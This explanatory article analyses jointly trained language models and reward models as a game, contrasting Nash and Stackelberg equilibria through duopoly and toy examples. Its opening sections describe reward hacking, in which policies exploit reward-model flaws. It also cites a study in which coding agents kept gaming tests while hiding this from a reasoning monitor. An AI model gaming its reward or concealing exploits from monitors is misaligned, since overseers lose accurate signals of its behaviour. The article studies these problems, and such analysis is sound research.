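# Stackelberg equilibrium and Nash equilibrium in the joint training of language models and reward models

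## Why is training a language model with its reward model a game?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model assigns probabilities to possible responses given a prompt, and the RLHF literature calls it the policy. People cannot grade every response that training produces, so developers first fit a second model, the reward model, to a limited set of human judgements. They then adjust the policy until its responses score highly under the reward model. Often they then retrain the reward model on the new policy's responses, after which each model changes what the other learns from. Some researchers describe this pair using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Two of its concepts, the Nash equilibrium and the Stackelberg equilibrium, can give different answers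 about where the training should converge.

### From comparisons to a score

The best-known early result of the method is InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used human rankings of model outputs to fine-tune GPT-3. Evaluators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

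*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes the three phases of the standard procedure, then analyses what happens when developers repeat them. Developers first fine-tune a model on expert demonstrations to get a reference policy. Next they fit the reward model to human preferences. Finally they improve the policy by reinforcement learning. They sample responses from the policy, score them with the reward model, and raise the probability of those that scored well.

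The preferences usually take the form of pairwise comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), the formula puts the probability that a person prefers A at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

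Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the probability that an annotator chooses A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%. With equal scores it is 50%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores would change nothing. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The usual loss for one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose A and 1.70 if the annotator chose B, so a confident wrong prediction adds much more to the loss than a confident correct one.

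With the reward model in hand, developers train the policy to maximise

J(θ, φ) = E[r_φ(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here θ (theta) stands for the parameters of the policy π_θ, and φ (phi) for those of the reward model r_φ. The first term is the average score of the policy's responses y to prompts x. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of the reference policy π_ref. For a single response, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under π_θ to its probability under π_ref. A response that has become ten times as likely loses about 2.3β from its reward. The weight β can be very small. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set it to 0.0001, which lets the policy move far from π_ref.

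### Why a fixed reward model goes stale

A reward model only estimates true utility, meaning how good a response is by human preference, and it learns this estimate from the responses that annotators compared. Those responses came from an early version of the policy. As Wolf and colleagues explain, optimisation then shifts the policy towards responses unlike the ones in that data, where the scores are extrapolation. If the reward model overrates some quirk in these new responses, training makes the quirk more common, just as it would a real improvement. This outcome, in which responses score highly by exploiting the reward model's errors without being better by true utility, is called reward hacking.

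*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps against a fixed reward model, once on short stories and once on replies in clinical counselling. In both runs the reward model's score kept climbing, while the score on an outside benchmark rose and then fell, from 58.9 to 54.8 for the stories and from 3.69 to 3.37 for the counselling. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and about 60% of the counselling replies opened with "Okay", up from almost none. The benchmarks rely on language models as judges, so their scores are estimates too, but the counselling decline appeared under three different judges, and the repetition in the stories is obvious without one.

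Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, turns this pattern into a practical test, which checks whether the reward model's average score rises from one training step to the next while independently measured quality falls. Wahi also cautions against blaming distance alone. A policy can move far in a direction where the reward model stays accurate, and a short move can be enough if an exploit is close to the starting point. This limits how well the KL penalty can work. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, note that the penalty adds up all movement regardless of direction, so a superficial trick such as a flattering tone can raise the score while adding little to the penalty.

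Baldo and colleagues describe how developers have responded in part by moving from preference models to verifiable rewards, such as unit tests for code and answer checks in mathematics, which tolerate much longer optimisation. But no program can check whether a story is good or a counsellor's reply is kind, and Baldo and colleagues argue that preference models remain valuable for such tasks.

### What retraining buys

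If the reward model is kept, the obvious fix is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Wolf and colleagues describe this as a loop. In each round, the latest policy writes two responses to every prompt, annotators label the pairs, and developers train a new reward model on the old and new labels combined. They then train the policy further against the new reward model with reinforcement learning.

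One experiment tested the loop over four rounds, using a 410-million-parameter policy and 70-million-parameter reward models. A much larger reward model stood in for the human annotators, so "true" utility could be measured exactly. Repeating the loop helped considerably. After one round, policies that had moved far from their starting point fell to negative true scores, while policies from later rounds stayed positive at the same distance. The gap between estimated and true reward also narrowed. But the gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every design tested. Because the models are tiny and the annotator is simulated, the direction of these results is more trustworthy than the size of the effects.

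A larger experiment had less encouraging results. Baldo and colleagues took the exploits from their counselling run and built some 15,000 new pairs that ranked clean replies above exploitative ones. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original comparisons, fitted a new reward model, and trained a policy against it. The benchmark again rose and then fell while the score kept rising, and most of the exploits were new. On held-out comparisons, the old and new reward models were almost equally accurate, at 78.5% and 78.6%. *EvoRS* (2026), a paper on reward systems that change during training, concludes from earlier work that accuracy on a fixed set of responses does not ensure that a reward stays informative once the policy changes. However, Baldo and colleagues updated the reward model only once and then froze it again, so their experiment is better evidence about patching a reward model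 than about updating it continuously.

Wang and colleagues list three families of remedy for reward hacking: richer reward signals, limits on optimisation, and "co-evolution" of evaluator and policy. They describe developers as repeatedly retraining reward models and strengthening automated judges, but they also write that current pipelines typically optimise against static reward models. They don't estimate how common either practice is. Both statements can be true if developers freeze the reward model within a run and replace it between runs. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), another survey, points to a method called Cooper that instead optimises the language model and the reward model jointly. In what follows, co-training means any arrangement that trains both models in the same loop, so that each changes what the other learns from.

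### Two objectives that refer to each other

Co-training changes the mathematics, because the reward model now has an objective that depends on the policy. Gauthier and colleagues write it as a loss to minimise:

L(θ, φ) = E[ℓ(x, y; φ)] + Ω(φ)

The average is over responses y that the current policy produces. The term ℓ measures the reward model's error on one response, and Ω is a regularisation term that discourages extreme parameters. The analysis begins with a simplified case, where the error is half the squared difference between the score and true utility, and later extends to pairwise comparisons.

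Each objective depends on both sets of parameters. The reward model's φ enters J because it sets the scores that the policy's responses receive. The policy's θ enters L because it determines which responses the reward model must score accurately. The best value of either θ or φ is therefore defined only once the other is fixed. If the reward model is frozen, maximising J is an ordinary optimisation problem over θ alone. For the same reason, Wahi's paper treats adapting to a fixed evaluator and adapting to one that is itself being revised as different processes.

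Two players form a game when each has its own objective and is affected by the other's choice. Here the players are the language model and the reward model. Each player is a set of parameters together with a training procedure that adjusts them to improve one number, called its payoff.

### A game with four outcomes

In a small invented example, the policy can write plain answers or padded ones. People value a plain answer at 2 and a padded answer at 1. The reward model has two settings, sceptical and generous, and both have the same flaw of scoring a padded answer one point above a plain one. The sceptical setting gives 1 to a padded answer and 0 to a plain one, and the generous setting gives 3 to a padded answer and 2 to a plain one. The example leaves out the KL penalty and the regularisation term. The reward model's payoff is minus its loss, which is half the squared error. Each cell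 lists the policy's payoff first and the reward model's second.

| | Sceptical reward model | Generous reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Padded answers | 1, 0 | 3, −2 |
| Plain answers | 0, −2 | 2, 0 |

A player's *best response* is the choice that gives it the highest payoff given the other player's choice. The policy's best response is always padding, which gives it 3 rather than 2 against a generous reward model and 1 rather than 0 against a sceptical one. The reward model's best response depends on the policy. It should be sceptical if the answers are padded and generous if they are plain, because those settings match what people think of the answers it scores.

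A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other. The only one in this table pairs padded answers with a sceptical reward model, and ordinary alternating training finds it quickly. If training starts with plain answers and generous scores, the policy switches to padding. Its score rises from 2 to 3 while true utility drops from 2 to 1, which is reward hacking by Wahi's test. When developers retrain the reward model on the padded answers, it becomes sceptical and the policy's score falls to 1. Going back to plain answers would earn the policy 0, so neither model changes further. The reward model now scores every answer it sees accurately, but the answers are worse than they were at the start.

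The old resting point would remain even if the reward model had a third setting, besides the two bad ones, that scored padded answers at 1 and plain answers at 2, exactly as people do. The sceptical setting and this correct one both have zero loss on padded answers, so a reward model fitted only to padded answers gets no data that could distinguish them. Keeping the old comparisons alongside the new ones, which worked best in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, is one way to supply that data.

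The example is a *general-sum* game, meaning that one player's gain need not be the other's loss, as it must be in a *zero-sum* game. Going from padded answers and sceptical scores to plain answers and generous scores would raise the policy's payoff from 1 to 2 without lowering the reward model's. RLHF in its usual form is general-sum because the reward model is trained to score accurately, not to give low scores. Developers can also make the game adversarial on purpose. Wang and colleagues describe APO, a method that trains the two models against each other in an alternating min-max game.

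The same survey ends its discussion of co-evolution by warning that adaptation is not enough if the pair merely converges on "a newly obfuscated equilibrium of reward hacking". The table gives a concrete example. The survey uses "equilibrium" loosely and does not prove that any real training run has reached a Nash equilibrium, but it cites a study in which developers added a monitor of coding agents' written reasoning to the training signal. The agents kept exploiting their tests but stopped mentioning it in their reasoning.

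### What a solution concept is for

Nash equilibrium is a solution concept, a rule that picks out certain outcomes of a game as its solutions. Whether a given training algorithm reaches those outcomes is a separate question. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes the same distinction between game theory, which specifies the rational outcome, and reinforcement learning, which specifies a procedure by which an agent could reach one through experience. Ordinary reinforcement learning works well for improving a policy against a fixed reward model, which is a step towards a best response. The guarantee lapses when the reward model is learning too, because treating it as part of the environment is correct only while it is fixed.

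Garrido-Merchán also counts Nash equilibrium among the inadequate targets for learning in general-sum games, and the table shows one reason to agree. The cell that is best for people, plain answers with generous scores, is not a Nash equilibrium, because the policy could gain by padding its answers if the reward model stayed fixed. But under co-training, the reward model changes in response. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits first and allows for the other's reply. If the policy commits first, the equilibrium is the cell that is best for people. Gauthier and colleagues trace the failure of iterative RLHF to policy updates that don't account for the reward model's reply.

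## What did von Stackelberg propose, and how is his equilibrium defined today?

The idea of a player that commits first, anticipating the other's reply, comes from the economics of markets with few sellers. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg (1905–1946) set it out in 1934 in *Marktform und Gleichgewicht*, published in English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011). He observed in the book that economists had worked out what happens with a great many sellers and with only one, but still disagreed about the cases in between. The simplest of these is a duopoly, in which two firms supply the market.

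### Leaders and followers in a duopoly

The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot had offered a solution in 1838. In his model, each firm treats the other's output as given and produces the quantity that earns it the most. The market settles at a pair of quantities that neither firm wants to change, which game theorists now call a Nash equilibrium.

Von Stackelberg objected that a firm need not treat its rival's output as given. *Stackelberg* (Puu, 2018) explains that a firm may learn its rival's reaction function, the rule that gives the rival's best output for each output of the firm's own. The firm can then choose the output that earns it the most profit after the rival replies. Von Stackelberg called this firm's position independence, and the position of a firm that merely adapts dependence. Economists now call the two firms the leader and the follower.

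In these terms, Cournot's solution has two followers. Von Stackelberg added the case of one leader and one follower, and the case where both firms try to lead. He called the latter the Bowley duopoly, after the English economist Arthur Bowley.

### One market solved in two ways

Suppose the price is 100 minus the total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, the first firm's profit is

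(100 − q₁ − q₂ − 10) · q₁ = (90 − q₁ − q₂) · q₁

In Cournot's solution, firm 1 treats q₂ as a fixed number. Its profit peaks where the derivative with respect to q₁ is zero, so 90 − 2q₁ − q₂ = 0, which gives q₁ = 45 − q₂/2. Firm 2 has the same costs and reasons the same way, so q₂ = 45 − q₁/2. Only q₁ = q₂ = 30 satisfies both equations. The price is then 40, and each firm makes a profit of 30 per unit, or 900 in total.

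Now let firm 1 lead. The calculation runs backwards, starting with the firm that moves last:

1. The follower sees q₁ and chooses its best reply, q₂ = 45 − q₁/2.
2. The leader puts that reply into its own profit, which becomes (90 − q₁ − 45 + q₁/2) · q₁ = (45 − q₁/2) · q₁.
3. The derivative of this expression is 45 − q₁, so the leader produces 45.
4. The follower replies with 45 − 45/2 = 22.5.

Total output is 67.5, the price is 32.5, and the profit per unit is 22.5. The leader makes 1012.5 and the follower 506.25. Firm 1 gains only 112.5 by leading, while firm 2 loses 393.75 by following. Buyers benefit because the price falls from 40 to 32.5.

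The leader expands because the follower responds by producing less. When each firm produces 30 units, a firm that treats its rival's output as fixed gains nothing from a small increase in its own, because the lower price on its existing units cancels the revenue from the new ones. But a leader knows that the follower will cut half a unit for every unit the leader adds. That cut keeps the price half a point higher than it would otherwise be on each of the leader's 30 units, so expanding from there gains the leader 15 per extra unit. The gain shrinks as the leader's output grows and reaches zero at 45 units.

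The proportions are the same whenever price falls linearly with total output and the firms have equal unit costs. For a price of a − bQ, where Q is total output, and a unit cost of c, INOMICS's *Economics Terms A-Z* gives outputs of (a − c)/2b for the leader, (a − c)/4b for the follower and (a − c)/3b for each Cournot firm. The leader therefore produces 50% more than a Cournot firm, and the follower 25% less.

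### When both firms try to lead

If both firms produce 45, each expecting the other to follow, total output is 90 and the price falls to 10, which equals the unit cost, so neither makes a profit. Wako and Ohta, in *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations*, show that two retailers buying from one manufacturer likewise lose their whole margin when both act as leaders. Each cell below gives firm 1's profit and then firm 2's.

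| | Firm 2 leads | Firm 2 follows |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 leads | 0, 0 | 1012.5, 506.25 |
| Firm 1 follows | 506.25, 1012.5 | 900, 900 |

Von Stackelberg did not expect the outcome now called the Stackelberg equilibrium to last, because he did not expect a leader and a follower to keep their roles. The follower earns less, and Wako and Ohta quote his prediction that it "will make a new attempt to regain market dominance", after which the struggle starts again. He saw duopoly as central to a group of markets that he called *gleichgewichtslos*, literally "without equilibrium", which the translators render as "unstable" in the chapter *Landmark History of Economic Thought*.

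He also drew political conclusions from the instability. In the book's final chapter, he presents safeguarding equilibrium as a role of economic policy and includes a model of fascist corporative markets. Konow (1994), in *The Political Economy of Heinrich von Stackelberg*, calls him a National Socialist economist and describes his work as using neoclassical analysis to defend fascist economic policy.

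Later economists have disagreed about where such a market ends up. Puu expects "economic warfare" between two would-be leaders, presumably won by the firm with better financial backing. Heertje (1996), in *On Stackelberg's oligopoly theory*, concludes that a dynamic game will end at Cournot's solution. If the firms choose their roles only once, however, the two cells in the table with one leader are both Nash equilibria of the choice of roles. Against a leader, a firm earns 506.25 by following and nothing by leading, and it does better to lead if the other firm follows. The payoffs don't determine which firm leads, so the two may fight over it. In co-training the developer assigns the roles, so von Stackelberg's reason for expecting instability does not carry over.

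### From markets to control theory and patrols

Egbert and Sedlarski, in a comment on von Stackelberg's main works, write that the full potential of his contributions became apparent only after game theory and linear programming emerged. With game theory, economists could treat the duopoly as a two-stage game, in which the follower's strategy is a plan that assigns a reply to every output the leader might choose.

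Suppose the follower announces that it will produce 30 whatever the leader does. If the leader believes this, its best choice is also 30, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the two-stage game. But the threat is empty, because once the leader has produced 45, the follower would make 450 by carrying it out and 506.25 by producing 22.5. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfect equilibrium, which rules out such threats by requiring every player's plan to be a best response from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Eric Maskin, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2007, wrote in an endorsement of von Stackelberg's *Market Structure and Equilibrium* that the model had anticipated this concept by many years.

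The two-stage version assumes the leader knows exactly how the follower will react. In *Revisiting Stackelberg in his own light*, Denis Claude and colleagues (2025) return to what they present as the original description, in which information is incomplete. Their leader guesses the follower's reaction function, chooses its best action given that guess, observes the reply and revises the guess. This is closer to the position of a developer who can observe how a reward model changed after retraining but has no formula for the change.

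In 1973 the engineers Marwan Simaan and Jose Cruz published two papers on the Stackelberg strategy in general-sum games, which helped bring it into control theory. Control theorists study decisions that unfold over time, and they usually rely on the principle of optimality, which is that the remainder of an optimal plan is still optimal at each point the plan reaches. A Stackelberg leader's plan can violate this principle. For example, a government's best plan might be to promise low taxes on factories so that firms will build them. Once the factories exist, the government may prefer high taxes, because the promise can no longer influence the firms' decision to build.

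A further extension lets the leader commit to a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. If airport police always patrol the same terminal, an attacker can choose another. If they instead pick a terminal at random each day, using fixed probabilities, an attacker who watches for weeks will learn the probabilities but not where the patrol will be today. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria of Large General-Sum Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2019) lists the US Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshals Service and the Los Angeles Airport Police among the agencies that have adopted such games.

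Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm described a standard way to compute the best mixed commitment in 2006. As Blum and colleagues explain it, the method considers, for each of the follower's actions, the leader's mixed strategies that make that action a best response, and finds the one that gives the leader the highest expected payoff. Each search is a linear program, which maximises a linear expression under linear constraints. The leader then commits to the strategy with the highest expected payoff across all the searches.

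The earlier game of plain and padded answers is small enough to solve this way by hand. Suppose the policy leads and writes a plain answer with probability p.

- **Generous reward model.** The reward model's expected payoff is −2(1 − p) if it is generous and −2p if it is sceptical, so generosity is a best response when p is at least one half. The policy then earns 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p. The highest value allowed is 2.5, at p = ½.
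- **Sceptical reward model.** Scepticism is a best response when p is at most one half. The policy then earns 1 − p, which is at most 1, at p = 0.

The policy does best by padding half of its answers, which earns it 2.5, compared with 2 if it commits to plain answers alone. The cell that is best for people, plain answers with generous scores, is therefore the Stackelberg equilibrium only when the policy must commit to a single style. With mixing allowed, the average true utility falls from 2 to 1.5, because the policy writes just enough plain answers to keep the reward model on its generous setting and gets inflated scores on the rest. A language model already assigns probabilities to its possible answers, so the mixed case is hard to dismiss. The example depends on the reward model having only two settings, both flawed. If it could score each style correctly, the policy would gain nothing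 from padding.

### The definition as a bilevel problem

Let the leader choose x from a set X and the follower choose y from a set Y. Their payoffs are U_L(x, y) and U_F(x, y). The follower's best responses to x form the set

BR(x) = { y in Y : U_F(x, y) ≥ U_F(x, y′) for every y′ in Y }

A pair (x\*, y\*) is a Stackelberg equilibrium if it solves

maximise U_L(x, y) over x in X and y in Y, subject to y ∈ BR(x)

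The constraint contains another optimisation problem, because finding BR(x) means maximising U_F. Mathematicians call this a *bilevel optimisation* problem, with the leader's problem on the upper level and the follower's on the lower. The leader considers only pairs (x, y) in which y is a best response to x. In a Nash equilibrium, the leader instead compares its options with y held fixed.

The definition covers mixed commitment if X contains probability distributions and U_L and U_F are expected payoffs. Blum and colleagues note that the follower does not need to randomise. It knows the leader's distribution before it moves, so some single action is always a best response.

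With the objectives from co-training, and the policy as leader, the problem becomes

maximise J(θ, φ) over θ and φ, subject to φ ∈ argmin L(θ, φ′) over φ′

Argmin stands for the parameter settings with the lowest loss. The developer looks for the policy that will score best after the reward model has adapted to it. If the reward model leads instead, the levels swap, and the developer chooses φ for its effect on the policy later trained against it.

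### What happens when the follower is indifferent

If the follower has several equally good replies, the definition has to say which one it picks. The formula above leaves the choice to the maximisation, so the follower settles ties in the leader's favour. Game theorists call the result a *strong*, or optimistic, Stackelberg equilibrium, and Blum and colleagues adopt this rule. The *weak*, or pessimistic, version assumes that ties go against the leader:

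maximise, over x in X, the minimum of U_L(x, y) over y in BR(x)

A game with two options for the leader is enough to separate the versions. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 4, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Leader plays bottom | 2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the leader plays top, the follower gets 1 whether it plays left or right. An optimistic leader expects the follower to play left, so it plays top for a payoff of 4. A pessimistic leader expects the follower to respond to top with right, which would give the leader 0, so it plays bottom and gets 2.

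A leader that may randomise can often remove the tie itself. If it plays bottom 1% of the time, left becomes strictly better for the follower and the leader earns 3.98. Smaller probabilities bring its payoff arbitrarily close to 4. The same method works for the policy that pads half its answers. At one half the reward model is indifferent, but at 51% plain answers, being generous is strictly better for the reward model and the policy still earns 2.49. This is a good reason to treat the strong version as the default. The pessimistic problem may have no exact solution in such games, since the leader can approach the best payoff without reaching it. Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir fully worked out mixed commitment for finite two-player games, including those in which ties cannot be removed this way.

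Ties are harder to handle when the reward model is fitted to pairwise comparisons. The fit depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten points to every score leaves it unchanged but raises the policy's payoff by ten. Without a further rule, the follower has infinitely many best responses, and the leader's payoff has no upper or lower limit across them, so neither version of the definition can be applied. A regularisation term like the Ω in Gauthier and colleagues' loss can fix this by making the loss lower at one overall level of scores than at the others.

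### Observation and commitment

The leader's advantage depends on two assumptions, the first being that the follower observes the commitment. If firm 2 had to set its output without seeing firm 1's, firm 1 could not get firm 2 to produce less by raising its own output, and the two would be playing Cournot's game. If the leader commits to a mixed strategy, the follower needs to observe the probabilities but not the action the leader draws.

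The other assumption is that the leader cannot take the commitment back. Once the follower has settled on 22.5 units, the leader would earn more by reducing its own output. Puu points out that this gain is temporary. If the follower adapts and both firms keep making their best replies, a stable process leads to Cournot's solution, where the leader earns less than if it had stayed at 45 units. A firm therefore needs some way to bind itself, such as accumulating stock or building a production facility, the examples Wako and Ohta give.

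Co-training of the kind Wolf and colleagues tested roughly meets the first assumption, because each new reward model learns from the latest policy's responses. The reward model's reply is only approximate, since it learns from a finite sample with limited training. Co-training does not meet the second assumption, because developers train the policy against the new reward model as soon as it is ready. This is equivalent to the leading firm changing its output to suit the follower's 22.5. To keep the policy in the leader's role, a training method has to evaluate each policy update by the scores the policy would receive after the reward model had adapted to that update.

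## Why does the leader not best respond, and when do the two equilibria coincide?

In von Stackelberg's duopoly, the leader produces 45 units and the follower 22.5. If the follower's output were fixed at 22.5, a leader producing q₁ units would earn a profit of (67.5 − q₁) · q₁, which peaks at about 1139 when q₁ is 33.75. At 45 units the leader earns only 1012.5. Its output is therefore not a best response to the follower's, and the pair of outputs is not a Nash equilibrium of the game in which both firms choose at the same time.

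The leader keeps its output at 45 because if it cut to 33.75, the follower would raise its own output from 22.5 to 28.125, and the leader's profit would be about 949.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing their own choice while the other player's choice stays fixed. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, this is true of the follower but not necessarily of the leader, who only has to be unable to gain once the follower has responded to the change. *No-Regret Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Application to Electric Ride-Hailing* (2025) blurs this difference when it introduces the Stackelberg equilibrium as an outcome from which neither side has an incentive to deviate unilaterally. The duopoly leader does have such an incentive if the follower's choice stays fixed. The paper's formal definition is more precise, because it compares the leader's cost only with its cost at outcomes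 where the followers have adjusted to the leader's new action.

### The leader best responds to a rule

In the two-stage game, the follower's strategy is its whole reply rule, r(q₁) = 45 − q₁/2. The leader best responds to this rule by producing 45, which maximizes its profit when the rule is held fixed. But 45 is not a best response to 22.5, the quantity the follower produces in reply. If the follower's quantity stayed fixed at 22.5, the leader could earn more by producing a different amount.

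The follower's rule is also a best response to the leader's 45 units, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the sequential game. This equilibrium is subgame perfect because the rule gives the follower's best reply to every possible output, including those the leader never chooses.

When the policy leads in co-training, the reward model's reply rule is the developer's retraining procedure, which takes the policy's answers and returns reward model parameters. This procedure only approximates the best reply, so the policy's best choice against it may not be the Stackelberg equilibrium that a perfect fit would imply.

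### Partial and total derivatives

When payoffs are smooth, each deviation test becomes an equation. Take the policy's payoff J(θ, φ) and the reward model's loss L(θ, φ), and treat θ and φ as single numbers for now. At a Nash equilibrium, a small change in θ with φ held fixed must not raise J, so the partial derivative is zero:

∂J/∂θ = 0

A leading policy has to count what happens to φ as well. Let r(θ) be the reward model's best response to θ. The leader's payoff is J(θ, r(θ)), and by the chain rule its total derivative must be zero:

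dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + ∂J/∂φ · r′(θ) = 0

The second part of the sum, the *steering term*, is the effect of the reward model's parameters on the policy's payoff multiplied by the effect of the policy on those parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning against the current reward model follows the partial derivative and leaves this term out.

Nobody has a formula for r in a real training run, but its slope can be found without one, by implicit differentiation:

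1. At the best response the loss is at its minimum in φ, so ∂L/∂φ = 0 at the point (θ, r(θ)).
2. This equation holds for every θ, so its left side does not change as θ changes. Differentiating it with respect to θ gives ∂²L/∂φ∂θ + ∂²L/∂φ² · r′(θ) = 0.
3. Solving for the slope gives r′(θ) = −(∂²L/∂φ∂θ) / (∂²L/∂φ²).

The numerator measures how much a change in the policy shifts the gradient of the reward model's loss. The denominator measures how sharply that loss curves around its minimum, so the reward model changes less when the curvature is higher. With many parameters, the second derivatives become matrices, and the division becomes multiplication by an inverse matrix. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) uses this derivation to define the leader's update for general-sum games.

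We can check this in the duopoly, where the leader produces 45 units and the follower 22.5. The partial derivative of the leader's profit is 90 − 90 − 22.5 = −22.5, so the leader would cut output if the follower's output were fixed. An extra unit from the follower lowers the leader's profit by 45, and the follower's reply has slope −½, so the steering term is (−45)(−½) = +22.5, which cancels the partial derivative.

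The method requires a nonzero denominator. A reward model fitted to pairwise comparisons may need regularisation to ensure this, because adding the same constant to every score does not change its loss. Both equations are also only necessary conditions for an optimum in the interior of the strategy sets, so a point can satisfy them and still be a minimum of the player's payoff.

### A policy that chooses a length

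An invented example shows how far apart the two equations can lead. A policy answers every prompt with y pages, where y is a positive number θ. True utility is 4y − y². It peaks at two pages and turns negative beyond four. The reward model gives a fixed number of points per page, so it scores an answer φ · y. Its loss is half the squared error on the answers the policy currently writes, so the best fit satisfies φθ = 4θ − θ², which gives

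φ = 4 − θ

The policy's payoff is its score minus a penalty that stands in for the KL penalty:

J = φθ − 0.125θ²

At the Nash equilibrium, ∂J/∂θ = φ − 0.25θ must be zero. Substituting φ = 4 − θ gives θ = 3.2 and φ = 0.8. True utility there is 2.56, below its maximum of 4.

The Stackelberg equilibrium accounts for how the reward model is refit when the policy changes. At the fit, both second derivatives of the loss equal θ², so r′(θ) = −1, which matches φ = 4 − θ. An extra page lowers the rate by one point on every page of the answer, so the steering term is −θ. The condition becomes φ − 0.25θ − θ = 0, which gives θ ≈ 1.78 and φ ≈ 2.22. True utility rises to 3.95.

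Here too, the leader's strategy is not a best response to the follower's. If φ were frozen at 2.22, the policy's best response would be θ = φ/0.25, or 8.89 pages, with a true utility of about −43. The table also shows what happens if the policy moves to 8.89 pages and the developer then refits the reward model.

| | Pages θ | Points per page φ | True utility | Policy's payoff J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
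| Nash equilibrium | 3.20 | 0.80 | 2.56 | 1.28 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, policy leading | 1.78 | 2.22 | 3.95 | 3.56 |
| Jump against the frozen reward model | 8.89 | 2.22 | −43.5 | 9.88 |
| After refitting to the jump | 8.89 | −4.89 | −43.5 | −53.3 |

Small training steps are enough to move a policy away from the Stackelberg point. At θ = 1.78 the partial derivative is +1.78, so ordinary training lengthens the answers. If the developer refits the reward model after each small step, the answers gradually lengthen to 3.2 pages. Each step raises the policy's payoff against the current reward model, but by the end the payoff has fallen from 3.56 to 1.28.

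The example favours the Stackelberg equilibrium in two ways. First, the refitted reward model is exactly right about the answers the policy writes, so the leader's payoff equals true utility minus the penalty, and maximising that payoff nearly maximises true utility. A reward model whose errors grew with length would reward the leader for increasing length. Second, the example excludes empty answers (θ = 0). Allowing them would add a second Nash equilibrium, in which the policy writes nothing and the reward model learns nothing, because every φ fits perfectly at θ = 0, including φ = 0, and the policy's best response to φ = 0 is to write nothing.

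### Why leading pays at least as well as any Nash equilibrium

In the duopoly and in both co-training examples, the leader earned more than at the Nash equilibrium. A leader can never earn less than at the Nash equilibrium, as long as the follower chooses the response the leader prefers whenever it is indifferent between several.

Let (x_N, y_N) be any Nash equilibrium. Because y_N is a best response to x_N, this pair satisfies the constraint in the leader's bilevel problem. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium (x\*, y\*) has the highest leader payoff of all pairs that do, so

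U_L(x\*, y\*) ≥ U_L(x_N, y_N)

A leader can always commit to its Nash strategy and collect its Nash payoff, so its Stackelberg payoff is at least as high. Fiez and colleagues state this result for followers that have exactly one best reply to every commitment, which rules out ties.

If the follower can break ties against the leader, the guarantee fails. In the earlier game with top and bottom, top and left form a Nash equilibrium that gives the leader 4, but a pessimistic leader limited to a single action gets only 2.

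The argument also assumes that the leader can commit to anything it could play in the Nash equilibrium. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin, and the leader wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose at random and the average payoff is zero. If the leader must openly commit to heads or tails, it loses every time. If it can commit to a fair coin toss instead, its average payoff is zero again. A language model already randomises over responses, so the assumption holds when the Nash equilibrium also consists of one policy and one reward model, but the argument can fail when that equilibrium randomises over whole sets of parameters.

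The result is stronger for finite games in which the leader can commit to a mixed strategy. Von Stengel and Zamir's *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004) shows that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval, which is a single number in generic games (those without coincidental ties). This interval compares favourably with the leader's payoffs in Nash equilibria and in correlated equilibria, where a shared random signal recommends an action to each player. Their later paper, *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010), covers more general strategy sets.

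The follower has no such protection. Fiez and colleagues note that it may or may not prefer the simultaneous game, and in the duopoly it loses nearly half its profit. The theorem also doesn't cover true utility, which is neither player's payoff. If J is a poor guide to what people value, a higher J doesn't show that they are better off.

### When the two equilibria coincide

The partial and total derivatives differ only by the steering term, so the two first-order conditions agree wherever that term is zero. The term is zero if the follower's choice has no marginal effect on the leader's payoff, or if the leader has no effect on the follower's reply.

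The latter case is easy to build from the page example. The reward model gets a second parameter, so that it scores an answer φ₁y + φ₂y², and the developer fits it to a fixed set of answers of many lengths. The fit recovers 4y − y² exactly, whatever the policy writes, so both equations give 1.78 pages. But the two equilibria can also coincide when the reward model is poor. A one-parameter reward model fitted once to answers of 1.78 pages doesn't change with the policy either. Its φ stays at 2.22, and the two equilibria coincide at 8.89 pages.

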